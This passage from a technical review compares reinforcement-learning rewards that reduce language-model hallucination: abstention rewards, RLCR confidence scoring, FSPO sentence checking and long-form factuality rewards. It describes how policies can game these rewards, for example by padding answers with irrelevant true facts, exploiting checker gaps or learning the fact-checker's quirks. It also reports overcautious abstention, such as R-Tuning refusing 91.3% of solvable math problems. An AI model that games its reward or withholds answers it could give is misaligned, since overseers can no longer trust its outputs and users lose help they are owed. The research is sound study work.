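The middle figures also help show whether rewarding only correct answers increases false statements. When models answered from memory, the two-valued reward raised accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points and wrong answers by 9 to 10, because the models almost stopped abstaining. When they could consult documents, wrong answers fell for Llama and rose slightly for Qwen. Most earlier studies did not compare the same model's answers to ordinary factual questions before and after training, as these figures do.

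The three-valued reward also suppressed some correct answers. With documents, for example, Llama's rate of wrong answers was 28.9 points lower than under the two-valued reward, and its rate of right answers was 7.8 points lower. About a fifth of the answers it withheld would, on balance, have been right. Across the four rows, this share ranges from 12% to 22%. That is reasonable, because under this reward the model should withhold any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right.

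Supervised training was much worse at teaching the model when to abstain. R-Tuning trains a model to reply "I don't know" to training questions that it got wrong in all 256 attempts. The resulting model abstained on 91.3% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, although the starting model solved 83.0% of them. The model trained with the three-valued reward solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%. One likely reason is that GRPO scores the current model's answers throughout training, whereas R-Tuning relies on fixed labels.

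The team then varied the reward for abstaining. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG with documents. The second column is calculated from the abstention threshold formula.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

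Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of zero for abstaining is best. But they rank the policies by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which matches the training reward when abstaining earns zero. If an abstention were worth half a point to users, the policy trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The right reward for abstaining depends on how harmful a wrong answer is in a given use.

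This reward also needs an accurate verifier. When the team replaced the judge with a fixed rule, the policy gave no correct answers, answered 3.6% of questions wrongly and abstained on the rest, probably because the rule rejected correct answers worded differently from the reference. If a verifier rejects a share $f$ of correct answers, and $p$ is the probability that an answer is correct, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when $p(1-f) > 0.5$. At a rejection rate of 42%, the lowest that Huang and colleagues found for rules on general science questions, $p$ would have to exceed 86%, and at 50% answering would never have the higher expected reward.

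The method reduced wrong answers at every model size tested. On CRAG with documents, the share of wrong answers fell from about 45% to between 16% and 22% for two 3-billion-parameter models, and from 27% to 18% for a 32-billion-parameter model. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average share of wrong answers across the four question sets fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while accuracy stayed at about 51%.

### Rewarding honest confidence

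A policy can also answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the policy for a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 and use the reward

$$r = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if a fixed rule accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. They call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The subtracted term is the Brier score, an example of a *proper scoring rule*, which is a rule that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the true probability.

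If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$, so the maximum is larger for likelier answers. Suppose the policy assigns a 30% probability to the treaty having taken effect in 1921 and 20% to 1919. Answering "1921" with a stated confidence of 30% has an expected reward of 0.09. The same answer with 90% confidence has an expected reward of −0.27, and "1919" with 20% confidence has 0.04. The policy therefore does best by giving the likelier answer and stating the probability it assigns to that answer.

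Some other proper scoring rules would encourage deliberate errors. With the logarithmic score, the average reward for an honest report is $p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$, which is about −0.31 at $p = 0.3$. A deliberately false answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the policy would earn more by answering wrongly on purpose unless it was at least 65% sure. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty never exceeds 1, the reward for a correct answer. Without the first $c$ in the reward, the Brier score would also encourage deliberate errors.

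The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on either mathematics problems or a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages. The team removed one or both passages from two thirds of the questions, so the policy often had to answer with incomplete evidence. Each entry below gives accuracy, then calibration error.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | Rewarded for correctness only | RLCR |
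|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other tests | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other tests | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

In the first two rows, the calibration error of the policy rewarded only for correctness equals its error rate, so it must have assigned nearly full confidence to almost every answer. RLCR corrected most of this overconfidence on familiar kinds of question. On other tests it roughly halved the calibration error, which was still large.

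RLCR barely changes how many wrong answers the policy gives, because the policy still answers every question. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a positive average reward of 0.0025. To reduce false answers, a developer would have to withhold those with low stated confidence. After training on HotpotQA, the policy stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one about 68% of the time on the six other tests. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, withholding enough low-confidence answers to remove half of the wrong ones would also remove about a quarter of the right ones.

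Most of the extra tokens come from the text in which the RLCR model analyses its own uncertainty. Its responses on HotpotQA averaged 249 tokens, against 92 for the policy rewarded only for correctness. When told to skip the analysis, the trained RLCR model used 113 tokens and its calibration error rose only to 0.09. Asking the correctness-only policy to write the same analysis left its error at 0.34, so the reward improved calibration far more than the prompt did.

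A short stage of supervised training on examples of such analysis lowered RLCR's calibration error from 0.25 to 0.18 on the five tests outside mathematics, but it also lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%. Damani and colleagues suspect that the model forgot some of what it knew.

Later work has built on the same reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) uses RLCR as background for training models to reason about several possible answers.

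### Checking each sentence of the reasoning

None of these rewards penalizes a false sentence in reasoning that reaches a correct answer. Li and Ng address this with Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO). An automatic checker, HHEM-2.1, scores each sentence of the reasoning against Wikipedia passages as 1 (supported), −1 (contradicted) or 0 (neither). The reward for the whole response is the average of these scores, plus 1 if a fixed rule accepts the final answer.

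FSPO then changes how GRPO applies a response's advantage to each sentence. It flips the sign when the advantage is positive but the evidence contradicts the sentence, or when the advantage is negative but the evidence supports the sentence. For example, a response might correctly name a composer's birthplace but falsely say that she studied in Vienna. If the response has an advantage of 1.2, the sentence about Vienna gets −1.2 and the rest keeps 1.2. In a failed response with an advantage of −0.8, a supported sentence gets 0.8.

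The researchers used FSPO to train on 2,000 factual questions and ordinary GRPO to train on about 8,000 mathematics problems. A run took about 24 hours on four H100 GPUs. The table gives percentages of truthful or correct answers before and after training.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
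| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

These gains are large, but they overstate the effect of fact-checking because they include everything else the models learned. Training on the mathematics problems did not use the checker. Two of the starting scores on HaluEval-QA are also below chance, so part of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the expected format.

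A better comparison is with ordinary GRPO on the same data. In Li and Ng's experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, FSPO was more accurate than GRPO on both MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA throughout training. FSPO also did better than a version that used the same total reward without flipping any advantages, so the flipping itself seems to help. Li and Ng report these results only as curves, and for one model. Performance on HaluEval-QA was best with 2,000 factual questions, and using 8,000 lowered accuracy on MATH-500.

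A policy could exploit two gaps in FSPO's reward. An invented detail that the passages don't cover counts as neutral, so it keeps the response's positive advantage. A policy could also earn reward by restating the evidence, because a wrong answer after fully supported reasoning earns 1, the same as a right answer after neutral reasoning. FSPO's responses were about as long as GRPO's, so these runs showed no obvious sign of padding.

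FSPO needs reference passages for every training question. Sun and colleagues' GRPO-R avoids this by rewarding their activation-based reasoning score, but that score doesn't measure whether a statement is true. Grading the reasoning may add little once the reward discourages wrong answers. Wei and colleagues tried three ways of adding a score for reasoning quality to their three-valued reward, and the share of wrong answers on CRAG stayed between 19.1% and 19.4%.

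### Rewarding accuracy in long answers

A biography or an explanation contains many claims, and no single reference answer covers them. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found that released reasoning models did poorly at writing them. Across six sets of questions, web searches supported 44.7% of DeepSeek-R1's claims, compared with 55.0% of DeepSeek-V3's. Yao and colleagues had found R1 more accurate than V3 on short questions.

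Precision, the share of claims that are true, is the obvious reward, but a policy can raise it by saying less, since one safe fact scores as well as fifty correct ones. If the reward also counts true claims, the policy can raise it by adding true but irrelevant ones. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes wrote that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and continued with many correct facts about immigration law.

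The team's reward therefore has three terms:

$$r = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, w,$$

where $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ the number that are true. The last variable, $w$, is 1 if a judge prefers the response to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format earns −1.

The weight $\lambda$ determines how much accuracy the policy should give up for detail. Suppose one answer makes 10 claims, 9 of them true, and another makes 50, 40 of them true. Without the judge's term, their rewards are 0.84 and 0.82 when $\lambda = 0.01$, so the shorter answer scores higher. When $\lambda = 0.1$, their rewards are 1.05 and 1.16, so the longer answer scores higher even though it contains ten false claims instead of one.

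The team trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of the reward, after supervised training. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | True claims per answer | False or unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
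| Precision + detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision + judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding both precision and detail scored best on factuality, with the highest precision and more true claims than the original model. It also had the lowest win rate, because the policy added correct statements that were less relevant to the question. Adding the judge's preference to the reward brought the win rate back above 50%, but precision was 1.6 points lower than when precision alone was rewarded. Rewarding precision alone increased the number of true claims in this experiment, contrary to the researchers' general warning about shorter answers. The earlier supervised stage had reduced that number.

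Checking facts during training takes a lot of hardware. The fact-checker, VeriScore, extracts each claim, searches the web and asks a language model whether the results support it. The original version took about two minutes per response. Running the steps in parallel reduced this to under five seconds, using 32 H100 GPUs for checking in addition to 40 for training and generating responses.

The final evaluation also used VeriScore, although with different underlying models, and nobody checked the results by hand. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may have learned VeriScore's quirks. The judge's preference also brings back a learned standard of quality, and such judges can be biased.

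Other methods add similar safeguards. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines its factuality reward with a preference reward model, a format check and a length penalty. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) proposes a binary reward based on retrieved documents. An all-or-nothing reward for making no false claims removes the incentive to add irrelevant true claims. But an empty response would also earn this reward, so training needs another incentive to keep answers useful.

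### Comparing the remedies

These studies used different models, questions and definitions of hallucination, so their results can't be used to rank the remedies. The first three rows of the table compare each remedy with ordinary reinforcement finetuning, but the last two compare it with the model before training, which makes the remedy look better than it is.

| Remedy | Hallucination | Accuracy or quality | Needless abstention | Parameters |
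|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% unanswerable problems (Shi and colleagues), Qwen2.5-7B | Abstention on altered problems: 1% → 73% | Down 0–8 points on five tests | Not measured | 1.5–8 billion |
| Three-valued reward (Wei and colleagues), Llama 3.1 8B with documents | Wrong answers: 47.7% → 18.8% | 52.2% → 44.4% | About a fifth of withheld answers | 3–70 billion |
| RLCR (Damani and colleagues), HotpotQA | Calibration error: 0.37 → 0.03 | 63.0% → 62.1% | None, as it always answers | 7 billion |
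| FSPO (Li and Ng), Qwen2.5-7B | Correct on HaluEval-QA: 48.0% → 83.0% | MATH-500: 35.7% → 75.5% | Not measured | 7–8 billion |
| Precision + judge (Chen and colleagues), Llama 3.1 8B | False or unsupported claims per answer: 22.1 → 10.8 | 54.4% win rate | Not measured | 8 billion |

The three-valued reward has the strongest evidence for short factual questions. It cut wrong answers at every model size tested, and the loss of correct answers has been measured. It requires a verifier that accepts differently worded answers, so training takes more compute than with a simple rule. RLCR loses less accuracy and lets developers decide after training when the model should abstain. This suits an application whose tolerance for errors varies, provided the model's stated confidence stays accurate on that application's questions.

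Adding unanswerable problems serves a separate purpose, because a model can be cautious about obscure facts and still invent a missing condition in a word problem. These problems could be combined with the three-valued reward. If $u$ is the probability that a problem is unanswerable and $p$ is the probability that the policy's answer is correct when the problem is answerable, the policy would then gain from answering only if $(1-u)p > 0.5$. With $u = 0.1$, $p$ would have to be at least 56%, compared with 11% under Shi and colleagues' rule.

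Wei and colleagues ran the closest test of this combination. They gave abstention a reward of 1 on questions that the starting model had never answered correctly in 256 attempts. This reduced average wrong answers from 47.7% to 38.3% under the two-valued reward but made almost no difference under the three-valued one (18.8% and 18.9%). However, those questions did have answers, so the policy might still learn something from unanswerable problems that it does not learn from the three-valued reward.
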